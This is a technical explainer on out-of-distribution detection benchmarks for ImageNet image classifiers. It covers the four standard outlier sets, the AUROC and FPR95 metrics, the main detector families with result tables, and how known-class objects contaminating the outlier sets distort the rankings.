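# Out-of-distribution detection benchmarks and the safety of deployed image classifiers

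## What the benchmark measures and what safe use requires

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a machine-learning classifier was trained on. ImageNet-1k, a standard image dataset with about 1.2 million training photographs, has 1,000 classes, including animals, tools and vehicles. For a classifier trained on it, an image that shows one of these classes is a known-class image (in the literature, in-distribution or ID), and an image that shows none of them is an outlier (out-of-distribution or OOD). A detector scores each image and rejects those that score below a threshold.

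Since 2021, researchers have usually ranked detectors for ImageNet classifiers by how well they separate ImageNet photographs from four sets of outliers: iNaturalist plants, SUN scenes, Places scenes and Textures. Papers that report a better rank tend to present the work as a contribution to safety. Whether a better rank makes a classifier safer depends on what the four sets contain, what the metrics measure, and what the classifier's operators need from it.

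### Why classifiers need a detector

A standard classifier computes a number, called a logit, for each known class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probabilities always sum to one, and none of them is for "none of these". An ImageNet classifier therefore labels a photograph of a dandelion, which is not an ImageNet class, as some ImageNet class, perhaps daisy.

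The probability attached to that answer can be high, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. With three classes, logits of 5, 2 and 1 give the top class a probability of 94%, and so do logits of 1, −2 and −3, which are each four lower. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found an average top probability of 91%. They called such failures silent, since nothing in the output warns the user. They also found that outliers tend to get somewhat lower top probabilities than correctly classified images, so the maximum softmax probability (MSP) can be used as a detector. It is still the baseline for new detectors.

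The design suits what *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calls the closed-world assumption, that every image the model receives in use comes from the same distribution as its training data. A camera in a hospital, a field or a car will eventually produce images that violate this assumption.

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) lists three things a system can do with a rejected image: ask a person, steer towards a safe state, or abstain from a prediction. A wildlife survey might send the picture to a biologist, a vehicle might slow down, and a photo album might leave the picture untagged. Each response has drawbacks for the operator, and these also apply to every known-class image that the detector rejects by mistake. A better detector changes little if nobody has time to look at the rejected images.

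### The four outlier sets

The four sets come from *MOS* (Huang and Li, 2021), which also introduced a detector of the same name. Earlier tests had used small, low-resolution datasets with few classes, such as CIFAR and MNIST, and Huang and Li argued that those results would not carry over to large datasets. They trained classifiers on increasingly large subsets of ImageNet and applied the MSP baseline to each. The baseline wrongly accepted 17.34% of outliers with 50 known classes and 76.94% with 1,000.

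| Set | Source collection | How Huang and Li chose the images | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 859,000 photographs of more than 5,000 plant and animal species | Plant species picked by hand as absent from ImageNet-1k, then a random sample | 110 | 10,000 |
| SUN | 130,519 images of 397 kinds of scene | Nature scenes picked by hand as absent from ImageNet-1k, then a random sample | 50 | 10,000 |
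| Places | A scene collection with coverage similar to SUN's | Scene categories picked by hand as absent from ImageNet-1k, then a random sample | 50 | 10,000 |
| Textures | Photographs of textural patterns | The whole collection | 47 | 5,640 |

The category counts are correct. Huang and Li's supplement lists all 110 plant species and 50 scene categories each for SUN and Places. Bitterwolf and colleagues confirm the 5,640 Textures images and 47 patterns, but they count 9,822 Places images, while Huang and Li's paper gives 10,000. Huang and Li say their download files result from "deduplication and sampling", which may explain the missing 178.

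Two features of this selection matter for the rankings. First, SUN and Places overlap heavily, with 38 of the 50 category names, from badlands to wheat field, appearing in both lists. Papers usually report a plain average over the four sets, so outdoor scenes account for half of the result, and a detector that does well on landscapes benefits twice. Second, Huang and Li selected by category, and a category name such as "hayfield" or "sky" does not show what else a given photograph contains.

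The sets are still in use. *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) ranks its detector on all four. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark suite, keeps iNaturalist and Textures but not SUN and Places. Hassan and colleagues object that leaving those two out removes difficult test material.

### AUROC and FPR95

Two metrics dominate the rankings, and a small example shows how they work. A detector scores 20 known-class images and five outliers from 0 to 1, where a higher score means "more like a known class". The three lowest known-class scores are 0.30, 0.42 and 0.60, and the other 17 are above 0.70. The outliers score 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.65.

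FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of known-class images, so lower is better. In this example, the detector must accept 19 of the 20 known-class images, which puts the threshold at 0.42. Two of the five outliers score above it, at 0.50 and 0.65, so the FPR95 is 40%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a random known-class image scores higher than a random outlier. The example contains 20 × 5 = 100 such pairs. The outlier at 0.35 scores higher than one known-class image, the outlier at 0.50 higher than two, and the outlier at 0.65 higher than three. The known-class image scores higher in the remaining 94 pairs, so the AUROC is 94%, where chance would give 50%. Hendrycks and Gimpel offer a rough scale, which they call debatable, on which anything above 90%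 is "excellent". A detector with an excellent AUROC can therefore still have a threshold that accepts two in five outliers. If the highest outlier score fell from 0.65 to 0.55, the AUROC would rise to 95% but the FPR95 would not change.

FPR95 stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", but papers differ on which images count as positive, so their FPR95 values are not always comparable. Hassan and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of known-class images, as in the definition above, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) also treats known-class images as positive. If outliers are positive instead, the threshold has to reject 95% of outliers, and FPR95 is the share of known-class images wrongly rejected. In the example, rejecting at least 95% of five outliers means rejecting all five. The threshold then has to be above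 0.65, which also rejects three of the 20 known-class images, so the same scores give an FPR95 of 15% instead of 40%.

*Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) describes both definitions of the positive class, known-class images and outliers, and lists papers that cite one another but switch between the two definitions without explanation. Even the two editions of one benchmark differ: Yang and colleagues counted known-class images as positive in 2022, and Zhang and colleagues counted outliers as positive in 2023. The choice does not affect AUROC, which stays the same when the labels are swapped and the sign of the score is reversed.

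Neither metric depends on how common outliers are. Suppose a system sees 10,000 images, 100 of them outliers, and its detector has an FPR95 of 20%. It stops 80 outliers and lets 20 through. It also rejects 5% of the 9,900 known-class images, which is 495. Of the 575 images sent to a reviewer, about six in seven are false alarms. If 1,000 of the 10,000 images were outliers, just over a third of the images sent to the reviewer would be false alarms, but both benchmark numbers would be the same.

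### Two kinds of shift, and two kinds of outlier

The images a deployed classifier receives can differ from its training data in two ways. A new-class shift (semantic shift) introduces classes absent from training, as when an animal classifier receives a picture of a car. A covariate shift changes how images look but not their classes. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a blurry photograph of a dog, which the classifier should still label as a dog. The classifier should therefore reject the car but label the dog, provided it can still do so correctly.

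Outliers also differ in how closely they resemble the known classes. A northern elephant seal is a near outlier for ImageNet because it looks much like a sea lion, which is an ImageNet class, but biologists classify the two separately, partly because the elephant seal has no visible ears. A handwritten digit is a far outlier because it shares neither subject nor style with ImageNet's photographs.

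Researchers define near and far outliers differently. For Yang and colleagues in 2022, a near outlier differed from the training data only in its class, while a far outlier also looked different. Zhang and colleagues found this hard to apply to ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are so varied that almost anything resembles one of them. They instead sorted the outlier sets by how well existing detectors performed on each, which put iNaturalist and Textures in the far group. The finding that near outliers are harder to detect on ImageNet is therefore partly true by definition. The grouping still shows that two of the benchmark's four outlier sets are easy for existing detectors.

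### From a benchmark gain to a safety claim

These papers cite safe deployment as their motivation and report benchmark scores as their results. Huang and Li begin their abstract by calling detection "a central challenge for safely deploying machine learning models in the real world", then report a 14.33% reduction in average FPR95. Five years later, Hassan and colleagues open *Catalyst* by describing detection as critical for safe deployment and mentioning medical diagnosis and autonomous driving. They report a 22.25% reduction on ImageNet, but none of their experiments involves a diagnosis or a driving decision. Zhang and colleagues also see strong implications for safety-critical applications in a benchmark made of public image collections.

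The two percentages are calculated differently. The 14.33% reported in 2021 is a difference in percentage points, with average FPR95 falling from 54.30% for the best earlier detector to 39.97%. The 22.25% reported in 2026 is a relative reduction, from 21.89% to 17.02%, or 4.87 percentage points. Out of every 100 outliers, the 2021 improvement caught about 14 more and the 2026 improvement about five more. Both are real improvements on the benchmark, but the introductions leave readers to assume that safety follows from them, and none of these papers argues that it does.

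The assumption that a better benchmark rank means a safer classifier is sound only if five conditions hold. A gain that fails any one of them may still be useful to researchers, but it is not grounds for concluding that the classifier is safer.

1. The outlier labels are right. If a photograph in an outlier set does contain an ImageNet object, a classifier that recognises the object earns a penalty for it, and a classifier that misses it earns credit. The effect on scores can be large. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a comparison of 11 outlier sets with cleaned samples of the same sets, average FPR95 dropped from 22.6% to 12.2%, more than most new detectors gain.

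2. The score reacts to new classes. A close-up of a woven fabric differs from an ImageNet photograph in its class and also in its framing, detail and colour. A detector that picks up only the change of appearance would do well on Textures, and it would then go on to reject the blurry dog. Its users would lose correct answers and gain little protection against an unfamiliar object in a clear, ordinary photograph.

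3. The gain extends to near outliers. These are the images a person might also confuse with a known class, and a wrong label on one of them looks plausible enough for nobody to check it. Progress on far outliers does not guarantee progress here. In the results tabulated in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), ReAct, a detector that caps unusually large internal activations, beats the MSP baseline by 7.9 points of AUROC on iNaturalist. On SSB-hard, a near-outlier set, it leads by 0.9 points. Hassan and colleagues likewise found only marginal gains over the previous best detector when they tried to tell apart two similar collections of small images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

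4. Fewer errors get through at the threshold in use. FPR95 describes one threshold, set on ImageNet's own test photographs. A clinic may want a stricter one and a photo album a looser one, and the order of two detectors can change between them. Outliers are also only one source of error. The standard ResNet-50 classifier in the tests of Zhang and colleagues labels 76.18% of known-class images correctly. In the stream of 10,000 images with 100 outliers, it would get some 2,360 known-class images wrong before any rejection, whereas a gain of 4.87 points in FPR95 stops about five more outliers. A detector that also rejected many of those 2,360 images could prevent far more harm, and the benchmark gives it no credit for doing so.

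5. The gain survives a change of model and of images. Few operators run the exact network on which a paper reports its results, and hardly any of them classify ImageNet photographs. For *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), researchers ran 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that shared an architecture and training data and differed only in how they were trained. Many of the detectors worked well with the ordinary training recipe and got worse with others. Hassan and colleagues tested convolutional networks only, and write that an extension to transformers, the other main family of image classifiers, would take substantial further work.

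## How detectors score an image and how far results have risen

Every detector in these rankings reduces an image to one number, and the main families differ in what they compute it from. In ResNet-50, the network used for most of the ImageNet results, a series of layers turns the image into a feature vector a of 2,048 numbers, known as activations. A final layer computes the 1,000 logits as z = Wa + b, where W holds learned weights and b learned offsets. Some detectors use only the logits, some use the features, and some change the features before computing the logits. Detectors for vision-language models replace the logits with similarities between the image and a list of words. In all the formulas below, a higher score means the image looks more like a known class.

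### Scores from the logits

Three scores need nothing but the logits:

- MSP: maxₖ exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)
- Maximum logit: maxₖ zₖ
- Energy score: log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The maximum logit is the top class's raw score before softmax. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed the energy score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. The name comes from physics, where a familiar state has low energy. Strictly, the energy is therefore the negative of the formula above, but papers flip the sign so that known classes score high.

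Suppose a classifier with three classes produces the logits (6, 2, 1) for one image and (3, −1, −2) for another. The exponentials of the first set sum to about 413.5, with 403.4 from the top class, so the MSP is 0.976. For the second set, the sum is about 20.6, with 20.1 from the top class, so the MSP is again 0.976. No MSP threshold can separate the two images. Their energy scores are the logarithms of the two sums, about 6.02 and 3.02, so an energy threshold of 5 would accept the first image and reject the second.

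The second set is the first with 3 subtracted from every logit, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy score by 3. The logarithm of MSP equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. Liu and colleagues argue that known-class images tend to have both a higher maximum logit and a higher energy score, so subtracting one from the other cancels useful information. They give a real example in which a CIFAR-10 classifier scored a photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset and a picture of a house number. The softmax confidences were 1.0 for the photograph and 0.99 for the house number, and the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

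*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) offers an explanation of why MSP works even though softmax discards the level of the logits. A trained network filters for the patterns that distinguish its classes. An outlier usually contains few of these patterns, or contains them in unfamiliar combinations, so its feature vector tends to be shorter or to point in an unusual direction. A shorter vector shrinks the differences between logits, which lowers the top softmax probability. Pearce and colleagues also found that failures occurred most often because outliers and training images had similar features in the final layer, a problem that no score computed from those features can fix.

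Energy also calls for caution because it relies on the overall level of the logits, which training does not directly control. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the usual training loss unchanged. Results vary accordingly. On one CIFAR-10 network, Liu and colleagues cut average FPR95 from 51.04% with MSP to 33.01% with energy. On another, *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite order, with 37.17% for MSP and 48.25% for energy.

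Liang and colleagues propose a score called LogitGap, the top logit minus the mean of the next-highest ones. It equals 4.5 for both images in the example above, so, like MSP, it does not reflect the overall level of the logits. Unlike MSP, it preserves the size of the gap, which softmax compresses as probabilities approach 1. On a vision-language model, LogitGap reached an average AUROC of 79.23% over three outlier sets, compared with 77.15% for the equivalent of MSP and 74.80% for energy.

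### Scores from the features

Feature-based detectors ask how far an image lies from the training data inside the network:

- Mahalanobis distance: −minₖ (a − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (a − μₖ)
- Nearest neighbours: −‖a − a₍ₖ₎‖
- ViM: log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − α‖r‖

The Mahalanobis detector computes the mean feature vector μₖ of each class and a covariance matrix C, which records how widely the features vary and which of them vary together. It then measures the distance from an image's features to the closest class mean, giving less weight to deviations in directions where known-class images vary widely. The method assumes that the features form a mixture of Gaussians, or bell-shaped clouds, according to *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024).

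The nearest-neighbour detector does not make that assumption. It rescales all feature vectors to the same length and measures the distance from the image's vector to the k-th closest training vector. The operator has to store features from the training set and search them for every new image.

ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines the features with the logits. Training features vary mostly along a limited number of directions, and the residual r is the part of an image's feature vector that lies outside them. ViM multiplies the length of r by a constant α and treats the result as the logit of an extra class meaning "none of these". Ranking images by the softmax probability of that class gives the same order as the formula above, energy minus the scaled residual.

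In principle, these detectors can catch a wider range of outliers than MSP. Pearce and colleagues show that MSP catches an outlier only if it falls closer to a boundary between classes than nearly all the training data, whereas a detector that models the training clusters can catch any outlier that falls outside them. In practice, this requires modelling the clusters well. In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) found that with 1,000 classes, the Mahalanobis detector did worse than chance on SUN and Places, which they attribute to the difficulty of fitting Gaussians to so many classes.

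Later variants do much better. Zhang and colleagues tested them on the same type of network with three far-outlier sets: iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O (varied web photographs). The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 74.25%. A relative version, which subtracts the distance to one Gaussian fitted to all classes together, reached 86.38%. Nearest neighbours reached 90.18% and ViM 92.68%, both above the energy detector's 89.47%.

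### Changing the activations before scoring

The biggest gains on the four outlier sets since 2021 came from detectors that alter a, recompute the logits and then apply the energy score. Sun and colleagues noticed that outliers often drive a few activations to unusually high values. Their detector, ReAct, caps every activation at a limit c:

- ReAct: aⱼ becomes min(aⱼ, c)

Sun and colleagues set c, the cap on activations, at the 90th percentile of activations on known-class images. On iNaturalist, capping cut the FPR95 of the energy score from 55.72% to 20.38%. Averaged over the four sets, FPR95 was 31.43% with the cap at the 90th percentile, 44.57% at the 99th and 74.62% at the 65th. They chose the percentile by testing on images of random noise, so they did not need real outliers for this step.

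A year later, *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) introduced ASH, a detector that looks like the reverse of ReAct. It sets the lowest activations of each image, often 90% of the total, to zero. Its three variants treat the rest differently: ASH-P leaves them unchanged, ASH-B makes them all equal, and ASH-S multiplies them by exp(r), where r is the sum of all the activations divided by the sum of those that remain. ASH-S therefore amplifies the high activations that ReAct cuts down.

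Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, explain why both can work. Under their model of the activations, known-class images spread their total over many activations, while outliers concentrate it in a few. The highest activations then hold a smaller share of the total for known classes, which makes r larger. Their own detector, SCALE, keeps only the multiplication:

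- SCALE: aⱼ becomes exp(r) · aⱼ, for every j

For example, suppose a known-class image has activations (4, 3, 2, 1) and an outlier has (8, 1, 1, 0), so both add up to 10. Capping activations at 4, as in ReAct, leaves the known-class total at 10 and lowers the outlier's to 6. SCALE instead multiplies the activations by e^r, where r is the total divided by the sum of the top quarter of activations, here just the largest one. The known-class image has r = 10/4 = 2.5 and a multiplier of about 12.2, while the outlier has r = 10/8 = 1.25 and a multiplier of about 3.5, so the totals become about 122 and 35. Because the logits are computed from the activations, the energy scores tend to move apart in the same way.

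Xu and colleagues also conclude that setting low activations to zero hurts detection, and in their measurements AUROC fell as they zeroed more of them. But Djurisic and colleagues had found that ASH-P, which only zeroes low activations, improved detection, lowering average FPR95 on the four sets from 58.41% to 50.32%. Xu and colleagues' conclusion is probably too general. In both groups' results, scaling accounts for most of the gain.

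Changing activations can also change the predicted class. ASH-S lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.12% to 74.98%, and ReAct lowered accuracy by a little over one point in the ReAct paper's tests. SCALE has no measurable effect on accuracy because multiplying all activations by the same number preserves the order of the logits, apart from the small effect of b. Sun and colleagues point out that an operator can avoid the loss by using the altered activations for detection and the original ones for classification.

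### Scores for vision-language models

CLIP, the most widely used vision-language model in this research, learned from a large collection of captioned images. It turns an image into one vector and a text such as "This is a dog" into another, and the cosine of the angle between them measures how well they match. A list of class names is enough to make a classifier. With sₖ for the similarity between the image and the name of class k, the two main scores are:

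- MCM (maximum concept matching): maxₖ exp(sₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)
- NegLabel: Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ) / (Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ) + Σₘ exp(nₘ/τ))

MCM replaces the logits in MSP with similarities, and the temperature τ controls how strongly small differences count. NegLabel adds a second list of words for things outside the known classes, and nₘ is the image's similarity to the m-th word. These words are the 15% of nouns and adjectives in the WordNet dictionary that CLIP's text encoder places furthest from the class names. NegLabel's score is the known classes' share of the total match, so an image that matches "hayfield" better than any ImageNet class should score low.

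The word list can also cause mistakes. *NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025) shows an ImageNet photograph of a daisy that has a similarity of 0.319 to "daisy" but 0.348 to "blue-eyed african daisy", one of the negative words. At the usual τ of 0.01, that word outweighs the correct class by about 18 to 1. A beach photograph matched "costa rica" better than "beach". NegRefine uses a language model to remove such subcategories and proper nouns, which make up about a quarter of the list. It also raises an image's in-distribution score when a combined text such as "bee and tickseed sunflower" fits the image better than the negative word alone. This helps with pictures that show a known object among other things.

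### Training with example outliers

All the scores so far are post-hoc, meaning an operator can apply them to a trained model without changing its weights. Outlier exposure instead shows the classifier some outliers during training. It keeps the normal loss for known-class images and adds the term −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ for each training outlier, where K is the number of classes and pₖ is the predicted probability of class k. This term is smallest when all classes get equal probability, so the classifier learns to spread probability evenly across classes when it sees an outlier.

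*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that energy fine-tuning directly widens the energy gap between known-class images and outliers instead of forcing a uniform softmax. It adds two terms to the loss. With E as the energy score, max(0, A − E)² penalises known-class images that score below a margin A, and max(0, E − B)² penalises outliers that score above a margin B.

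Training with outliers can improve detection greatly. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues used a huge collection of small web images as training outliers and tested on six other sets. Average FPR95 was 33.01% for the energy score on the original network, 8.53% after outlier exposure, and 3.32% after energy fine-tuning. But the benefit depends on how well the training outliers represent those a deployed system will meet, which nobody chooses in advance. In tests by Liang and colleagues, outlier exposure cut the FPR95 of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 43.25% to 2.50% on Tiny ImageNet and from 53.10% to 35.84% on CIFAR-100, but did not reduce it on handwritten digits. The protocol they follow takes its training outliers from ImageNet, the parent collection of Tiny ImageNet, which may explain the near-perfect result there.

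Outlier exposure gives weaker results at larger scale. Zhang and colleagues trained on 200 ImageNet classes and used images of the other 800 as training outliers. Compared with plain MSP, outlier exposure raised AUROC on near outliers from 83.34% to 84.84% but lowered it on far outliers from 90.13% to 89.02%. ASH, which uses no training outliers, reached 93.90% on far outliers. They did not test outlier exposure with all 1,000 classes, because it is hard to find training outliers that do not overlap with the test outliers, so it is absent from their ImageNet-1k rankings.

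The detector in *MOS* requires retraining the classifier but uses no outside images. It divides the classes into eight groups, such as animals and artifacts, and gives each group an "others" category. A photograph of a dog then serves as an "others" example for every group except animals. The score is −minₖ oₖ, where oₖ is the probability of "others" in group k, so an image scores low only if "others" has a high probability in every group.

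### Results with the classifier held fixed

Progress is clearest in a series of papers that tested detectors on the same four datasets with the same kind of ResNet-50. Each cell gives FPR95 followed by AUROC, in percent. The heading gives each detector's year, but the MSP, Mahalanobis and energy figures are baselines that Sun and colleagues reported in 2021.

| Outlier set | MSP (2016) | Mahalanobis (2018) | Energy (2020) | ReAct (2021) | ASH-B (2022) | ASH-S (2022) | SCALE (2023) |
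|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 54.99 / 87.74 | 97.00 / 52.65 | 55.72 / 89.95 | 20.38 / 96.22 | 14.21 / 97.32 | 11.49 / 97.87 | 9.50 / 98.17 |
| SUN | 70.83 / 80.86 | 98.50 / 42.41 | 59.26 / 85.89 | 24.20 / 94.20 | 22.08 / 95.10 | 27.98 / 94.02 | 23.27 / 95.02 |
| Places | 73.99 / 79.76 | 98.40 / 41.79 | 64.92 / 82.86 | 33.85 / 91.58 | 33.45 / 92.31 | 39.78 / 90.98 | 34.51 / 92.26 |
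| Textures | 68.00 / 79.61 | 55.80 / 85.01 | 53.72 / 85.99 | 47.30 / 89.80 | 21.17 / 95.50 | 11.93 / 97.60 | 12.93 / 97.37 |
| Average | 66.95 / 81.99 | 87.43 / 55.47 | 58.41 / 86.17 | 31.43 / 92.95 | 22.73 / 95.06 | 22.80 / 95.12 | 20.05 / 95.71 |

Since the network is the same throughout, the improvement comes from the scores. MSP accepts about 67 of every 100 outliers, while SCALE accepts about 20. Most of the progress on scenes came in a single step, with ReAct. From ReAct to SCALE, FPR95 fell only from 24.20% to 23.27% on SUN and rose from 33.85% to 34.51% on Places. The average still fell by 11.4 points over those two years, and three quarters of that fall came from Textures. ASH-B and ASH-S look equally good on average, but ASH-S is nine points better on Textures and six points worse on each of the scene sets.

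In 2026, Hassan and colleagues reported an average of 17.02% for Catalyst, the lowest of these figures for a convolutional network. They started from 21.89%, somewhat above the 20.05% given here for SCALE, so the Catalyst and SCALE results are not exactly comparable.

FPR95 values from other sources are not always comparable with those in this table. For the energy score on iNaturalist with a ResNet-50, Xu and colleagues report an FPR95 of 55.72% in the four-set comparison and 31.33% under the OpenOOD v1.5 protocol, although the AUROC values are nearly the same (89.95% and 90.63%). Most of the FPR95 gap probably arises because OpenOOD v1.5 treats outliers as the positive class.

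Tuning can also make reported results too optimistic. Zhang and colleagues note that several earlier papers chose their detectors' settings using the test images. To avoid this, their own benchmark sets aside 1,763 OpenImage-O images for tuning.

### What a different classifier contributes

Results depend on the network as well as the score. The average FPR95 of MSP on the four sets is 66.95% with ResNet-50, 73.51% with MobileNet, a small network for phones, and 76.96% with the 101-layer network that Huang and Li used for *MOS*. The *MOS* average of 39.97% therefore does not belong in the table above. Its FPR95 is 9.28% on iNaturalist, 40.63% on SUN, 49.54% on Places and 60.43% on Textures. A 2021 detector with a retrained final layer had thus already matched SCALE on iNaturalist, though it was far behind on Textures.

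CLIP has a different architecture from ResNet-50 and much more training data, and NegLabel adds a dictionary. Comparing different scores within each model, and the same basic score across models, helps separate these effects. AUROC is the safer metric here because it does not depend on which class is treated as positive. The ResNet-50 figures come from Xu and colleagues and the CLIP figures from Ansari and colleagues.

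| Classifier | Score | iNaturalist AUROC | OpenImage-O AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | MSP | 88.41 | 84.86 |
| ResNet-50 | SCALE | 98.02 | 93.95 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | MCM | 94.59 | 92.00 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | NegLabel | 99.49 | 93.74 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | NegRefine | 99.57 | 95.00 |

MSP and MCM use the same formula, so the difference between their results, 6.2 points on iNaturalist and 7.1 on OpenImage-O, is roughly the effect of changing the model. Replacing MSP with SCALE on the ordinary ResNet-50 gains more, over nine points on both datasets. NegLabel's word list adds 4.9 points on iNaturalist but only 1.7 on OpenImage-O, where NegLabel scores slightly below SCALE.

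"Outlier" also means something different for the two models. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has had no labelled examples of the 110 plant species in the iNaturalist set. CLIP may well have been trained on images of many of them, with their names in the captions. For CLIP, an outlier is an image of something missing from the operator's list of classes. Detecting such images is useful, but it shows less about how the model handles things absent from its training data.

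### Signs of saturation

Detectors have little left to gain on iNaturalist. NegLabel accepts 1.91% of the plant images and NegRefine 1.47%, a difference of 44 images in 10,000. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked iNaturalist images by hand and found an ImageNet class in 2.5% of them. Both detectors' rates are below that figure, so the remaining differences are smaller than the error in the labels.

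Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, state that performance on the conventional benchmarks has saturated. The nine CLIP-based detectors they tested all had an AUROC between 90.35% and 94.83% on iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O combined. When they split ImageNet's classes into known classes and outliers, the same detectors scored between 67.42% and 80.95%. The saturation is specific to the conventional outlier sets, and out-of-distribution detection remains an open problem.

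Places is a partial exception because SCALE still accepts about a third of the dataset's images, which is easy to overlook given the high AUROC of 92.26%. Whether these acceptances are errors depends on what the photographs contain.

Some researchers have started to move away from the four sets. Hassan and colleagues still used all of them in 2026, but Xu and colleagues had already moved their four-set results to an appendix in 2023 and built their main comparison on OpenOOD v1.5. Noda and colleagues treat iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O as the conventional test. Ansari and colleagues keep only iNaturalist, because manual checks had found ImageNet objects in too many pictures from the other three. In their ImageNet experiments, Liang and colleagues replace all four with NINCO, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD.

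## Known classes inside the outlier sets

The benchmark counts an error each time a detector accepts a Places photograph, which is fair only if none of those photographs shows an ImageNet class. In 2023, Bitterwolf and colleagues drew about 400 random images from each of eleven outlier sets and searched them for ImageNet objects, including objects in the background. They left unclear cases, at most 6.7% of a sample, out of the count.

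Of the images inspected, 59.5% of those from Places, 25.6% of those from Textures and 2.5% of the iNaturalist plants contained a known-class object. Given the sample size, the true share for Places is probably within five percentage points of the estimate. SUN was not inspected. Its share is probably high too, because it shares most of its categories with Places, but this is a guess.

### Two kinds of contamination

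Some outlier categories overlap with an ImageNet class by definition, which Bitterwolf and colleagues call categorical contamination. In Places, "hayfield" overlaps with the ImageNet class "hay", "cornfield" with "corn", and "ocean" with "seashore". The Places category "underwater" mostly shows coral reefs and scuba divers, which are also ImageNet classes. In Textures, "honeycombed" overlaps with "honeycomb" and "cobwebbed" with "spider web".

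Incidental contamination occurs even in categories whose names suggest no overlap with the known classes. A photograph filed under "sky" may contain a plane, and one filed under "striped" may show a zebra. Deleting categories by name therefore removes only some of the contamination. The version of Textures used in the ViM paper omits four overlapping categories, but 20.0% of its images still show a known class.

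ImageNet's classes cover so many everyday objects that an ordinary photograph of a place is likely to include one. A close-up of a single plant has less room for other objects, which probably explains why far fewer images in the iNaturalist set contain ImageNet classes.

### Why a better model can score worse

Bitterwolf and colleagues show the effect with two classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a stronger vision transformer (ViT). Both use MSP as the detector and reject an image when their confidence is below 38%. One photograph shows a pole, which is an ImageNet class, beside an empty desert road. The ViT recognises the pole and accepts the image, which counts as an error, while the ResNet-50 is not confident in any class and rejects the image, which counts as a success.

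Another photograph shows a flying fox, a large bat that is not an ImageNet class, with oranges in the background. The ViT predicts "orange" with high confidence. The ResNet-50 wrongly predicts "squirrel monkey", but its confidence is so low that the detector rejects the image, which the benchmark counts as another success. This example is more debatable than the desert road. The photograph does contain oranges, but that label doesn't help a user who submits a picture of a bat, and an operator might prefer a rejection.

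To measure the effect, Bitterwolf and colleagues recomputed FPR95 after removing the images with known objects. With a ViT on the Places sample, the results were:

| Detector | FPR95, full sample | FPR95, cleaned sample | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 59.5% | 39.9% | 19.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 58.3% | 32.0% | 26.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 60.2% | 37.9% | 22.3 |

The MSP figure equals the contaminated share of Places by coincidence. Mahalanobis leads MSP by 1.2 points on the full sample, which most readers would call a tie, and by 7.9 points on the cleaned sample. Relative Mahalanobis goes from slightly worse than MSP to slightly better, but the cleaned sample has only about 150 images, so its two-point lead there amounts to about three images.

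The large falls are better supported than the changes in ranking. They also agree with the 2026 comparison *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, where cleaning roughly halved the average FPR95.

### A floor under FPR95

The contaminated shares limit how low FPR95 should go. Suppose a detector treats a photograph with a known object like any other known-class image. At the FPR95 threshold, it accepts 95% of these photographs. Such photographs make up 59.5% of Places, so the detector accepts 0.595 × 0.95 = 56.5% of the set even if it rejects every true outlier. The same calculation gives 24.3% for Textures.

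Known objects in the outlier set also limit AUROC. If images containing them score like ImageNet photographs, a detector has a 50% chance of ranking a pair of the two correctly. Even a detector that ranks every other pair correctly would have an AUROC on Places of 100 − 59.5/2, or about 70.3%.

The table sets these limits beside the best ResNet-50 results in the series from MSP to SCALE.

| Outlier set | Images with a known object | FPR95 floor | Best FPR95 | AUROC ceiling | Best AUROC |
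|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 56.5% | 33.45% (ASH-B) | 70.3% | 92.31% (ASH-B) |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24.3% | 11.93% (ASH-S) | 87.2% | 97.60% (ASH-S) |
| iNaturalist | 2.5% | 2.4% | 9.50% (SCALE) | 98.8% | 98.17% (SCALE) |

On Places and Textures, the published results are far below the supposed floors. Published averages over the four sets are also below their floor, which would be (56.5 + 0 + 24.3 + 2.4)/4 = 20.8% even if SUN contained no known objects. SCALE's average is 20.05%, and Hassan and colleagues report 17.02% for Catalyst.

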